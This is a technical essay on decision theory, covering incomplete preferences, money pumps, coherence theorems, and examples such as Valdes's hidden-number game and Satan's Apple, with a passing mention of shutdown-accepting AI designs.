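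Gaps in people's preferences are common enough for psychologists to model them. *Choices without preferences* (2025), a paper in *Psychological Review*, describes the completeness axiom as neither normatively compelling nor psychologically plausible and develops an account of rational choice without it.

### A trading world with a gap in it

Let A be the egg, A-minus the same egg less a dollar, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A-minus and cannot rank B against either. It starts with one of the three, and a trader offers it the other two in turn, each in exchange for whatever it then holds. The agent knows the order of the offers in advance and cares only about what it ends up with.

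Suppose the agent starts with A and the trader offers B, then A-minus. The agent may accept both offers, since it doesn't prefer A to B or B to A-minus. It then has A-minus when it could have kept A. Ruth Chang suggested this pump in 1997, and Gustafsson discusses it in his book. The pump doesn't force the agent to lose anything, since it could refuse either offer without acting against a preference.

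Thornley's rule removes even the possibility of a loss by forbidding an agent to take an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. Giving an item up counts as turning it down.

| Starts with | Offers, in order | Where it may end without the rule | Where it may end with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, A-minus | A, B or A-minus | A or B |
| A | A-minus, B | A or B | A or B |
| B | A, A-minus | A, B or A-minus | A or B |
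| B | A-minus, A | A or B | A or B |
| A-minus | A, B | A or B | A or B |
| A-minus | B, A | A or B | A or B |

In four of the six orders, the agent's preference for A over A-minus is enough to protect it. For example, an agent that starts with B and accepts A-minus will trade up when offered A. The agent is at risk only when A-minus is the last offer and it is holding B. It has then already turned down A, either by swapping it for B or by refusing to trade B for it. In both cases the rule bars the agent from taking A-minus, so it keeps B.

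An agent with cyclic preferences could also escape its money pump by resolving in advance to refuse, but it then had to turn down something it preferred. The agent with incomplete preferences gives up nothing, because it doesn't prefer A-minus to B. Thornley proves that the rule never makes such an agent act against a preference, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which offers are coming, and that it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent can either take X or go on to a choice between Y and Z. It goes on only if at least one of Y and Z isn't worse than X. For the rule to make it act against a preference, the rule would have to bar Y as worse than X and leave it with Z, although it prefers Y to Z. But then Z would also be worse than X, by transitivity, and the agent would have taken X at the start.

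Gustafsson has a second money pump that does force a loss. He assumes that the rationality of a choice depends only on what the agent can still reach. An agent that holds B and can no longer get A is then not irrational to swap B for A-minus. But swapping A for B and then B for A-minus is irrational as a whole, and he holds that an irrational sequence must contain an irrational step, so the mistake must be giving up A. The agent is therefore required to take A whenever the alternative leads to a choice between A-minus and B, and an agent that obeys this requirement can be forced into a loss. Thornley rejects Gustafsson's assumption, at least as a prediction of how agents will behave, because an agent that remembers giving up A can, and has good reason to, take that into account when it next chooses.

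The rule can leave an agent with a worse option than it could have had. Suppose an agent holds A-minus, and a trader will exchange A-minus for B and then B for A, but not A-minus for A directly. The rule, read literally, permits the agent to keep A-minus even though two trades would have brought it A, because the agent has turned down only B, which is not better than A-minus. Thornley fixed this in a reply to John Wentworth and David Lorell's *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) with a wider rule he calls Caprice. It discards any sequence of trades whose result is worse than that of another available sequence, and lets the agent pick arbitrarily among the rest. Under Caprice, the agent trades A-minus for B and may then keep B or trade it for A.

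### Petersen's result

Sami Petersen turned the idea into a set of theorems in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). He uses a finite decision tree in which each node is either a choice for the agent or a chance event, and every path ends in an outcome. A plan specifies what the agent will do at each choice node it might reach. He calls an agent invulnerable if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain.

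He starts from a rule called Strong Maximality, which Bradley proposed in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). The agent rejects every option that it considers worse than some other option. It then rejects any option it considers exactly as good as a rejected one, and repeats this step until there is nothing more to reject. The rule always leaves at least one option if and only if the agent's preferences contain no cycle of "at least as good as" in which one of the steps is a strict preference. This condition is weaker than transitivity.

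Petersen adds memory to Bradley's rule. Under his version, Dynamic Strong Maximality, a plan is acceptable if it passes Bradley's rule now and never counted as worse than another such plan at an earlier point. He proves that a plan acceptable at the outset stays acceptable as the agent moves through the tree, and that any plan acceptable later was already acceptable at the outset. The agent therefore never carries out a plan when it preferred another that was available.

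When there are chance nodes, the proofs also assume that the agent has precise probabilities, that its preferences don't change, and that it values a plan by averaging over what the plan leads to in each contingency. If the agent picks its favourite plan afresh at every node, the probability of an event must also not depend on what the agent intends to do afterwards, but this condition is unnecessary if the agent reasons backwards from the end of the tree. Memory matters here too, because backward reasoning with Bradley's rule alone can still leave the agent worse off. A journal version, whose abstract is on PhilPeople, characterises the most permissive choice rule of this kind for preferences that are incomplete but transitive.

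Wentworth objects that small decision trees are a poor model of real environments, where an agent rarely knows which trades it will be offered. The theorems apply to trees of any size, so complexity alone doesn't make them inapplicable. Ignorance matters more, because an agent that is wrong about the tree can choose badly. But so can a maximiser with the same false beliefs, and Petersen reasonably attributes the error to those beliefs in both cases.

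### A committee with vetoes

Wentworth became interested in incomplete preferences through economics. He wanted to know what utility function financial markets maximise, given that nobody can reliably exploit them. In an earlier post, *Why Subagents?*, he concluded that markets need not have a utility function. A market of traders who each maximise utility can be unexploitable even if the market as a whole is not a maximiser, and any unexploitable system with incomplete preferences can be viewed as a committee of maximisers.

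His committee accepts a trade only if every member gains, so no series of trades can leave it with something that a member likes less than what it started with. It therefore cannot be money-pumped. Where the members disagree, the committee won't trade in either direction, and its preferences have a gap. Nau generalises this picture in *The shape of incomplete preferences*. If we delete completeness from a standard set of axioms for choice under uncertainty, a set of expected utilities, rather than a single one, represents the agent's preferences.

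Wentworth and Lorell use themselves as the committee, with a pizza to share.

| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David's utility | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John's utility | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. John vetoes any trade from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any trade from anchovy to pepperoni. If "no preference" meant "equal utility", anchovy would have the same utility as both mushroom and pepperoni, which would make those two equal in utility. So pepperoni, mushroom and anchovy are related in the same way as A, A-minus and B.

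A committee that refuses every unwelcome trade can miss a gain. If it holds mushroom and could swap it for anchovy, then anchovy for pepperoni, it never makes the first swap. It keeps its mushroom, although both members would prefer pepperoni. Thornley had already noticed this in a footnote to his post.

### A contract that closes the gap

Wentworth later changed his mind. He credits Nate Soares with persuading him that the members of such a committee have a reason to sign contracts with one another, and that these contracts turn the committee into a utility maximiser. The argument also casts doubt on Thornley's hope of using preferential gaps in AI systems that accept being shut down.

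A simplified case shows how a contract works. Suppose the committee will receive one pizza and one offer to swap it. With probability 0.2, the pizza will be mushroom and the offer will be anchovy. With probability 0.8, the pizza will be anchovy and the offer will be pepperoni. Without a contract, a veto stops both swaps.

If John and David both give up their vetoes, John gains a lot and David loses, because the swap David dislikes comes up four times as often as the one John dislikes. They therefore agree that John will give up his veto for certain and David will give up his with probability 0.25, decided by a random draw when they sign.

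| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David expects | John expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Neither keeps a veto | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Randomised contract | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2.8 | 1.4 |

The randomised contract keeps the chance of anchovy at 0.8 and replaces the 0.2 chance of mushroom with a 0.2 chance of pepperoni. Both of them prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so each is better off by 0.2.

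Wentworth and Lorell claim that this is always possible when one option is better than another and a third is unranked against both. Giving up John's veto more often makes anchovy more frequent and giving up David's makes it less frequent, so they set the probability of giving up one veto to 1 and adjust the other until anchovy is as frequent as before. If no such trio exists, the options fall into tiers, with everything in a higher tier better than everything in a lower one, and numbering the tiers gives a utility function. Preferences that contain a trio are therefore unstable until the agent becomes a maximiser. The exception for agents without a trio is narrow. If the egg and the album are still unranked after a dollar is added to the egg, then the egg, the egg plus a dollar and the album form a trio.

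The contract needs a good deal to go right:

- Both kinds of offer must have some chance of arising. If nobody ever offers anchovy for mushroom, John has nothing to give David.
- John and David must hold similar beliefs about the offers. If David thought the mushroom case had a probability of only 0.05, he would expect to lose about 0.14 by signing. (Wentworth and Lorell suggest that bets or insurance between the members might sometimes repair this.)
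- They must sign before they know which pizza they have. Once mushroom is on the table, John can only lose by giving up his veto.
- The contract must bind. If the draw goes against David, he will want his veto back.
- Somebody must look ahead. The members are short-sighted when they trade and far-sighted when they sign, which Wentworth and Lorell admit is odd, though a designer or an evolutionary process could do the looking ahead for them.

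The argument is presented as a sketch. If the members valued a pizza partly for what they could later exchange it for, its value would change as time ran out, and the contract would have to cover a whole policy instead of a fixed set of preferences.

Thornley replies that the contract improves only on a committee that refuses every trade some member dislikes. An agent that follows Caprice looks ahead, sees that it can trade mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, and makes the first trade without any contract. This reply works when later trades lead to the better pizza. In the example with one offer there are no later trades, and only an agent that compares whole plans before it learns which pizza it holds can get the gain. Petersen's rule compares plans this way, but an agent that does so may be closer to a maximiser than Thornley would like.

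### Acting as if the gap were closed

Charlie Steiner, commenting on Thornley's post, accepted that the blocking rule works but objected that it defeats its own purpose. The agent has incomplete preferences and a memory, but it acts consistently with its past choices, and after enough of them it will look from the outside like an agent with complete preferences.

A longer run of trades suggests otherwise. Once the agent trades A for B, the rule bars A-minus, so the agent acts as if it preferred B to A-minus. But if the trader offers A again, the agent may go back to it. The trader may then offer improved versions, A-plus and B-plus. If the agent refuses B-plus to keep A, the rule bars B from then on, and once the agent has held A-plus, the rule bars A. The older items drop out one by one, but the choice between A-plus and B-plus stays as open as the choice between A and B was. *Invulnerable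 Incomplete Preferences* proves a theorem to this effect for an agent that keeps discovering unforeseen branches of its tree. If the options divide into classes, ranked within each class and unranked across classes, at least as many options stay open as there are classes. If the new branches contain no new options, no options are closed off. The proof assumes transitive preferences and a tree without chance nodes.

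Wentworth's own objection is harder to answer. On his reading, Petersen's agent completes its preferences at the start by picking one acceptable plan, and from then on behaves as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Petersen's article had already described a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will stop, but it still picked the hay arbitrarily. In his reply to Wentworth, Petersen adds that an agent may choose differently when it meets the same menu again, so its first choice doesn't reveal a strict preference.

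Wentworth is right about the trading world taken by itself. Every policy that the rule allows ends with A or B, so all of these policies maximise a utility function that assigns 1 to A and B and 0 to A-minus. The agent's preferences are incomplete, but its behaviour in this world doesn't show that, and every undominated policy in this world maximises utility.

To get one, the agent has to face more than one menu. Petersen gives a pair of menus that works. One has A-plus, A and B, and the other has A-plus, B and B-plus. Suppose a fair coin decides which menu the agent gets. We can then compare two policies.

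| | Heads: A-plus, A or B | Tails: A-plus, B or B-plus |
|---|---|---|
| Policy P | B | A-plus |
| Policy Q | A-plus | B-plus |

If P maximised utility, B would have at least as much utility as A-plus, and A-plus at least as much as B-plus. B would then have at least as much utility as B-plus, but the agent prefers B-plus to B. Still, no policy dominates P, because on heads nothing on the menu is better than B, and on tails nothing is better than A-plus. So the existence claim is true here.

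The result depends on judging domination separately for each coin face. Before the toss, P offers even chances of B and A-plus, while Q offers even chances of B-plus and A-plus. Q is P with one prize improved, and it gives every member of a committee a higher expected utility. Philosophers disagree about such cases. Statewise Maximality permits an agent not to prefer Q to P, because P's prize is not worse than Q's however the coin lands. Stochastic Dominance requires the agent to prefer Q. Francis and Gustafsson defend Stochastic Dominance in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, and Petersen's rule also excludes P if the agent makes its plan before the toss.

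An agent that plans like this and can randomise is a utility maximiser within any finite world that it foresees. The proof uses the geometry behind the complete class theorem, with committee members in place of hidden states. Each plan has a list of scores, one per member. If no other plan is at least as good for every member and better for at least one, the plan maximises some weighted average of the members' utilities. For instance, the randomised pizza contract maximises twice David's utility plus John's. On that scale, mushroom is worth 4 and anchovy and pepperoni are worth 7 each, so the committee is content to end up with either anchovy or pepperoni.

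Even so, part of Thornley's case still holds, because the weights are not part of the agent's preferences. The agent could just as well have picked a plan that fits other weights, and it may do so when it meets a world it had not foreseen. A utility function based on its past choices could therefore still predict its next ones wrongly.

Incomplete preferences also raise a separate problem under risk. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that incomplete preferences over a rich enough set of options cannot satisfy both the independence axiom and a principle called Negative Dominance. Roughly, this principle allows an agent to prefer one gamble to another only if it prefers some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second.

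None of this supports the stronger claims. An agent that ranks A above B and B above A-minus is an ordinary maximiser, and it never takes a loss in the trading world, whatever order the offers come in. Since maximisers can exist and survive there, the universal claim and the selection claim are both false.

### Whether pressure would close it

Thornley thinks an agent will face no pressure to complete its preferences. If it can see the trades ahead, it avoids the losses by following Caprice. If it can't, it never learns what it missed and has no reason to change. Wentworth answers that an agent can plan for the future without knowing which trades it will be offered. Thornley replies that such an agent can still treat the trades as a lottery and avoid any choice it disprefers given its beliefs.

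A designer or a training process could detect losses that the agent doesn't. In Thornley's example, a short-sighted agent must pick A or B. Half the time, picking B would lead to an offer of A-plus, so an agent that picks A misses out. The other half, picking A would lead to an offer of B-plus, so an agent that picks B misses out. If the agent picks A with probability p, it misses out with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 whatever p is, so giving it a preference between A and B gains the designer nothing. If the first situation arises 60% of the time instead, making the agent always pick B reduces the probability of missing out to 0.4. Teaching the agent to look ahead reduces that probability to zero. In this example at least, the designer gains more from foresight than from complete preferences.

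Wentworth's best point here is that the agent in Thornley's examples is indifferent between keeping its incomplete preferences and completing them. Thornley concedes that this remains a problem for him. If nothing restores the incompleteness, even a weak or accidental pressure could remove it, whether or not it was harming the agent.

Real markets offer some evidence. They are full of people who earn a living by arranging contracts, so if contracts complete preferences anywhere, they should do so there. Wentworth and Lorell report that most economists nevertheless deny that a typical market behaves like a single maximiser. Either the economists are wrong, or large gains are lying unclaimed, or the conditions for the contracts often fail. (One commenter doubts that economists mean quite this when they deny that a market has a "representative agent".)

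Researchers could test this more directly by training agents that start with preferential gaps in worlds where both kinds of swap arise. They could vary how often each kind arises, how far ahead the agents can see and whether they can commit themselves in advance, then repeat the test with the extra dollar. The results would support Wentworth's view if small improvements began to settle choices that they had not settled before, and the agents did better as a result. They would support Thornley's view if the gaps survived in agents that did as well as maximisers. Records of ordinary choices will be harder to use, because the observer doesn't control which menus the agent faces. *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?* (Ribeiro and Cajueiro, 2025) finds that without completeness, checking whether such choices fit the model becomes computationally hard.

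## Games in which no option is best

Thornley's agent has no utility function because it cannot rank some of its options. In a game with infinitely many options, even a player who can rank every outcome may follow an undominated policy that maximises no utility function. Valdes built such a game in *Let's look for coherence theorems*, a reply to Thornley's essay. The post tests the conjecture that any policy that maximises no utility function is dominated by another policy.

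### A bet against a hidden number

The hidden state is a whole number (0, 1, 2 and so on). The player can refuse to play and get 0, or name a whole number. A player who names a number gets −1 if it equals the hidden number and 1 otherwise. In the full version, the player names a number by choosing "increment" that many times and then "stop", one choice per turn, so there is no limit on how long the game can last.

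Only the order of the three payoffs matters. Valdes remarks that −1 might stand for losing everything and dying, and 1 for getting a cookie. Any utility function that ranks winning above refusing and refusing above losing therefore fits the game. Setting the utility of refusing to 0 and of winning to 1 only fixes the zero and the unit of the scale. Losing then has utility −L for some positive L.

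Refusing is undominated, because a player who names n does worse than one who refuses whenever the hidden number is n.

But refusing never maximises expected utility. If the prior gives the number n probability p(n), naming n has expected utility (1 − p(n)) − L × p(n), or 1 − (1 + L) × p(n). This is above 0, the utility of refusing, whenever p(n) is below 1/(1 + L). Since the probabilities add up to 1, at most 1 + L numbers can have a probability of 1/(1 + L) or more. Naming any of the infinitely many others is better than refusing, whatever the prior and however bad the loss. The existence claim is true here, at least for players who cannot randomise.

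One reader objected that this standard for domination is too demanding. Refusing a bet is undominated only because the bet might lose, however good the odds, and a player who turns down every good bet for that reason seems to be doing something wrong. Valdes replied that the complete class theorem uses the same standard. A standard that ruled out refusing would have to refer to the odds, but a coherence theorem is supposed to prove that a competent agent must act as if it had odds.

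### Every number is worse than another

No policy at all is a maximiser under a full-support prior that is countably additive. This stronger result is derived here and is not in Valdes's post. Countable additivity means that, for an infinite list of mutually exclusive possibilities, the probability that one of them occurs is the sum of their separate probabilities.

Every number n has a probability p(n) above zero of being the hidden one. Because the probabilities of all the numbers add up to 1, they must eventually fall below p(n). Some other number m is therefore less likely than n to be the hidden one, and naming m is worth more. Refusing is also worse than naming some of these numbers. Randomising doesn't help, because a player who picks at random still has some chance of losing and so expects less than 1. Since there are single numbers worth arbitrarily close to 1, naming one of them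 is worth more than that.

Suppose the hidden number is 0 with probability 1/2, 1 with probability 1/4, 2 with probability 1/8, and so on. If losing has utility −1, naming n has expected utility 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, which rises towards 1 as n grows but never reaches it.

| Number named | Chance that it is the hidden number | Expected utility if losing costs 1 | Expected utility if losing costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
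| 0 | 1/2 | 0 | −499.5 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 0.5 | −249.25 |
| 2 | 1/8 | 0.75 | −124.125 |
| 8 | 1/512 | 0.996 | −0.955 |
| 9 | 1/1,024 | 0.998 | 0.022 |
| 19 | 1/1,048,576 | 0.999998 | 0.999 |

Even with a loss of 1,000, the game has no best option. Naming a number is better than refusing from n = 9 onward, and each number after that is better than the one before.

The universal claim is true of this game only if we restrict it to full-support priors, which rule no number out. A player who is certain that the hidden number isn't 7 can name 7 and win for sure, so naming 7 maximises expected utility under that prior.

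### Changing the assumptions

**Finitely many numbers.** If there are ten possible numbers, all equally likely, naming one is worth 0.9 − 0.1L, where L is the size of the loss. Refusing is best if L is greater than 9 and ties for best if L is exactly 9. If L is less than 9, refusing is never best, whatever the probabilities, because at least one of the ten numbers has a probability of 1/10 or less.

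Refusing is dominated if the player can randomise and scores a policy by its average payoff. Suppose she picks one of N numbers at random. If the hidden number is not among them, she wins. If it is, her average payoff is (N − 1 − L)/N, where L is the loss for naming the hidden number. This is positive when N is greater than 1 + L. With a loss of 1, choosing among three numbers beats refusing whatever the hidden number is, and with a loss of 1,000 she needs at least 1,002 numbers. Valdes's model avoids this by including the result of every die roll in the hidden state. A random choice then loses in some states, so refusing stays undominated.

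A different policy gives an existence claim that still holds under randomisation (also derived here). The player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, then names the number of tails. She names 0 with probability 1/2, 1 with probability 1/4, and so on.

No policy dominates the coin-tosser's. Suppose a rival policy did at least as well against every hidden number. If it had some chance of refusing, it would fall short of 1 by at least that chance against every number, and the coin-tosser would beat it against large numbers, which she hardly ever names. So the rival must always play. It must also name each number no more often than she does, or it would do worse against that number. Since both sets of probabilities add up to 1, they must be identical, so the rival is the same policy.

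The coin-tosser does not maximise expected utility under any countably additive prior either. Whatever the hidden number is, she has some chance of naming it, so her expected utility is below 1, and choosing some single number always gives a higher expected utility.

**A merely finitely additive prior.** Some theorists allow a prior that gives each number probability 0 and the whole set of numbers probability 1. Every number is then worth 1 and refusing is worth 0, so every number is a best choice. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2019) prove a general result in *What finite-additivity can add to decision theory*. If losses are bounded below, and both priors and random choices may be merely finitely additive, every undominated policy is a maximiser, with no conditions on the states, actions or data. In Valdes's game, a player who could pick a whole number with all equally likely would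 have probability 0 of picking any given hidden number. She would score 1 against every hidden number and dominate everyone else, including the coin-tosser. But no finite run of coin tosses can produce such a choice.

Such priors can also lead an agent to accept bets that together guarantee a loss. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, imagine that God will choose one of infinitely many planets, and that the archangel Gabriel thinks each equally likely. Satan offers Gabriel a bet on every planet. On planet n, Gabriel pays $2 if God chooses it and receives $1/2ⁿ if God doesn't. Each bet looks favourable to him, but if he takes them all, he loses $2 on one and wins less than $1 in total on the rest.

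**Infinitesimal probabilities.** An infinitesimal is greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive fraction. In *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals*, Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2021) prove that if players can mix their policies, every undominated policy is best among the ordinary policies for some prior that gives every state a positive probability, perhaps an infinitesimal one. One such prior for the policy of naming 7 uses an infinitely large whole number H. It gives 7 a probability of 1/H² and spreads the rest evenly over the other numbers up to H. Naming 7 then loses with probability 1/H². Any other ordinary policy that always plays has an ordinary positive probability of naming some other number, so it loses with a probability on the order of 1/H, which is infinitely larger. The theorem doesn't cover refusing to play, which is dominated once players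 can mix policies.

**An infinitely bad loss.** If losing has utility minus infinity, then under a full-support prior naming any number has an expected utility of minus infinity, because every number has some chance of losing. Refusing is therefore the only best policy. Someone who would refuse at any odds because losing means death may have such a utility in mind. But minus infinity is not a real number, and the preference violates the continuity axiom.

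### Waiting for a better moment

A game can also lack a best policy even when nothing in it is uncertain. Suppose a player receives a reward of 1 − 1/t for stopping at step t, and 0 for never stopping. The reward is 0 at step 1, 0.5 at step 2, and 0.99 at step 100. The reward rises with every step, so stopping at any step is dominated by stopping one step later, and never stopping is dominated by stopping at step 2. A random stopping time is likewise dominated by the same random time delayed by one step.

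If utility is the reward, the universal claim is true of this game, and the existence claim is false because every policy is dominated. The same holds for the game in which a player names a number and receives that much utility. But no reward in the first game exceeds 1, so the existence claim can fail without unbounded utility.

A player who decides one step at a time can always get more by waiting once more and then stopping than by stopping now. If she waits every time for this reason, she never stops and gets nothing. Arntzenius and colleagues tell a similar story about a man in Purgatory who is offered two days in Heaven for each day he spends in Hell. His days in Heaven begin only when he stops accepting the offer. He accepts every time, so he spends eternity in Hell.

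*Optimal stopping under general dependence conditions* (1983) uses a 1967 theorem of Siegmund's on when a best stopping rule exists. The theorem requires the expected size of the largest reward to be finite, which it is in this game. It also requires the reward for never stopping to equal the limit superior of the rewards for stopping, which is the highest level that they keep returning to or approaching. The game fails this second condition, because that level is 1 and the reward for never stopping is 0. If we change the reward for never stopping to 1, never stopping becomes the best policy.

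A small risk restores a maximum too. Suppose that after each step there is a 1% chance that the game ends and pays nothing. Stopping at step t is then worth (1 − 1/t) × 0.99ᵗ⁻¹. This value rises until step 10 and falls after step 11. Steps 10 and 11 tie for best, each worth about 0.82.

### Satan's Apple

Arntzenius and colleagues' best-known example is about sensible choices taken together. Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many numbered pieces, and Eve may take any she likes. If she takes infinitely many, God expels her from the Garden, but any finite number is safe. Either way, she eats what she took. She wants above all to stay in the Garden, and then to eat as much apple as possible.

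Satan advises Eve to consider one piece at a time. If she takes only finitely many of the other pieces, taking piece 1 as well gives her more apple and does not get her expelled. If she takes infinitely many of them, God will expel her anyway, and piece 1 still gives her more apple. Either way, she does better to take piece 1, and the same reasoning applies to every other piece. Eve therefore takes every piece and is expelled from the Garden.

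Suppose first that Eve has to choose all her pieces at once. Arntzenius and colleagues reject the step from "taking piece 1 is better, whatever else she takes" to "she ought to choose a set that includes piece 1". That step is valid in finite cases. If someone is choosing among finitely many outfits and their green trousers improve every combination, they should wear the green trousers, because there is a best outfit and it must include them. But Eve has no best set, because any infinite set is worse than taking nothing and any finite set would be better with one more piece.

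They argue by the same reasoning that Gabriel need not take every bet just because he finds each one favourable. If they are right, infinite sets of bets cannot show that an agent's beliefs or preferences are defective.

Now suppose that Eve has to decide about the pieces one after another, faster and faster, so that she finishes within an hour. If she can bind herself in advance, she can commit to taking the first million pieces and no more, but a better commitment is still always available. If she cannot bind herself, what she should do depends on how she thinks her present choice will affect her later ones. If she expects that taking piece 1 would lead her to take them all, and that refusing it would lead her to refuse them all, she should refuse. This influence on her later choices has to be extremely reliable, because, as Jamie Dreier pointed out, if each later piece carried even an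 independent chance of one in ten million that she would take it, she would end up taking infinitely many with probability 1.

Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that if Eve thinks her choice has no influence on the later ones, she is rationally required to take every piece. To make this easier to accept, they replace Eve with an infinite line of advisers, each of whom decides about one piece in a separate cubicle. Adviser 37 cannot affect the others, so he does best for Eve by recommending piece 37. Every adviser reasons well, but together they get her expelled. Arntzenius and colleagues think Eve suffers because she cannot bind herself, not because she is irrational.

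Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, rejects this defence, which relies on the principle that a decision rule is not at fault if it leads to disaster only for agents who cannot bind themselves. He argues that this principle has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory, and that we should give it up.

Either way, the example shows that ruin through an endless series of trades does not by itself prove that an agent lacks a utility function. Eve's preferences are complete and transitive, yet her choices ruin her. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* calls this pattern a discontinuity at infinity, in which the choices converge on a limit much worse than the values leading up to it, and points out that such agents are open to a money pump although their preferences have no obvious defect. The example does not affect arguments from finite money pumps, such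 as the three penny trades.

### When a best policy must exist

With finitely many policies, one of them must have the highest expected utility, as long as each has a well-defined one. With infinitely many, two conditions are enough if they hold together:

- The set of policies is compact. For present purposes, this means that every infinite sequence of policies contains a subsequence that closes in on some available policy.
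- Expected utility is upper semicontinuous. When policies close in on a limit, the limit is worth at least as much as the level that their expected utilities approach. The value may jump up at the limit but may not drop.

To see why, take a sequence of policies whose expected utilities approach the least upper bound, the lowest number that no policy's expected utility exceeds. By compactness, a subsequence converges to an available policy. By upper semicontinuity, that policy's expected utility is no lower than the bound, so no policy does better.

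The stopping game meets the first condition and fails the second. Stopping at later and later steps approaches never stopping, which is an available option, but the value drops from nearly 1 to 0. Eve's case is similar, because taking the first piece, the first two, the first three and so on approaches taking them all. The turn-by-turn version of Valdes's game is also similar. Choosing more and more increments approaches never choosing "stop", in which case the rules assign the player an arbitrary fixed number, which is worth less than 1 under a full-support prior.

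A penalty for naming larger numbers can give such a game a best option. If winning is worth 1 and losing 0, the chance of losing is 1/2 for naming 1, 1/4 for 2, 1/8 for 3 and so on, and each unit of the number named lowers utility by 0.01, then naming 6 is best, with an expected utility of about 0.92. Naming 7 would add 0.01 to the penalty but reduce the expected loss by less than that.

Whether a given prior has a best policy is a separate question from whether every undominated policy is best for some prior. On the second question, *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) states the complete class theorem for infinite problems, assuming compactness, semicontinuity and a closed set of achievable scores. Even under these assumptions, an undominated policy may be only a limit of policies that are each best for some prior.

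*On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (2016) proves a sharper result for cases where the set of hidden states is compact and scores vary continuously from state to state. In these cases, a policy is a maximiser for some prior exactly when no rival beats it by a fixed margin in every state. Valdes's game meets these conditions if we add a state with no hidden number and treat it as the limit of larger and larger numbers. The coin-tosser is then a maximiser for a player certain that there is no hidden number, but there is still no best policy under a full-support prior.

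### Settling for nearly the best

A natural reply to all these games is that an agent doesn't need an exact maximum. A near-optimal policy comes within a chosen margin of the least upper bound, and if that bound is finite, such a policy exists for every margin above zero. With a margin of 0.001, a player in Valdes's game can name 10 if the penalty for losing is 1, or 19 if it is 1,000. In the stopping game, the player can stop at step 1,000. If each piece of Eve's apple is half the size of the one before, the first ten pieces give her all but a thousandth of the apple.

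Arntzenius and colleagues give similar advice to someone whom God allows to choose any finite lifespan. If the value of a longer life rises towards a ceiling, the person should pick a very large number. If it rises without limit, even that advice fails, because no number is close to best. We can then only say that two years is a better choice than one, and three better than two. They add that choosing one large number over another needs no special explanation, any more than a donkey's choice between two equally good bales of hay does.

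This reply restores most of what a defender of the maximisation view needs in bounded games. An observer who knows the player's utilities and prior cannot predict which number she will name, but can predict that she will not refuse if she is competent.

Even with this reply, refusing does not approximately maximise expected utility. Refusing is worth 0, while the least upper bound is 1 under every countably additive prior, so refusing falls short by the full value of a win. But if the prior puts nearly all its weight on very large numbers, the coin-tosser almost never names the hidden one, and her expected utility is nearly 1. For any margin, however small, every policy that always plays comes within that margin of the bound under some prior. Once players can randomise, the policies that always play are the only undominated ones, so in this game the existence claim holds only for policies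 that come arbitrarily close to maximising expected utility.

### Whether the game has to be infinite

Real agents have limited time and finitely many actions, so it matters whether a finite game could also have no best option. Valdes left open the case where every run of the game ends within some fixed number of turns.

A limit on the number of turns does not guarantee a best option. If the player can say any whole number in a single move, the game against the hidden number takes one turn and still has no best option. There must also be finitely many states and finitely many actions at each turn.

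Even a long game then has only finitely many complete plans. In Valdes's example, a player hears the last digit of a roll between 1 and 20 and can either pass or bet that a second roll will be higher. A plan chooses one of these two actions for each of the ten possible digits, so there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, plans. Further turns multiply the number of plans but keep it finite. If payoffs are fixed and the player can mix plans, the finite complete class theorem therefore rules out a counterexample in any such game.

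Valdes's own conjecture differs slightly in that the player cannot randomise and the utilities only have to respect the order of the outcomes. If all the outcomes are ranked, the conjecture is true for finite games. The proof below was derived for this report.

Number the outcomes from worst to best, starting at 1, and let M be larger than the number of states. Give outcome k the utility −1/Mᵏ, so that each step down the ranking loses far more utility than all the steps above it could gain. For an undominated policy, give each state a probability proportional to Mʳ, where r is the number of the outcome the policy reaches in that state.

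Any other policy that leads to different outcomes must do worse than the undominated policy in at least one state, or it would dominate it. In that state it falls at least one rank, which lowers its weighted utility by at least Mʳ × (1/Mʳ⁻¹ − 1/Mʳ) = M − 1. In any other state it can gain less than Mʳ × 1/Mʳ = 1, since no utility reaches 0. There are fewer than M − 1 such states, so the gains cannot make up for the loss, and the undominated policy is the unique best.

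In the game with ten hidden numbers, setting M = 11 in this recipe gives each number equal probability and makes a loss 11 times as bad as a win is good, so refusing is best. With infinitely many states, no M is large enough.

But Valdes allowed for outcomes that the player cannot rank, and then the conjecture fails even in finite games. The coin that decided between two menus already gave one counterexample, and a single choice made before the toss gives a simpler one. The agent has three options, involving the egg and the album that it cannot rank even when one of them gains a dollar:

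| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| The wager | egg | album |
| The egg for certain | egg and $1 | egg and $1 |
| The album for certain | album and $1 | album and $1 |

The wager is undominated, because the egg and a dollar is no better than the album, which the wager gives on tails, and the album and a dollar is no better than the egg, which it gives on heads. Yet the wager does not maximise expected utility for any utility function and prior. The egg with a dollar or the album with a dollar, whichever has the higher utility, is worth more than both the plain egg and the plain album, and so more than any gamble between them.

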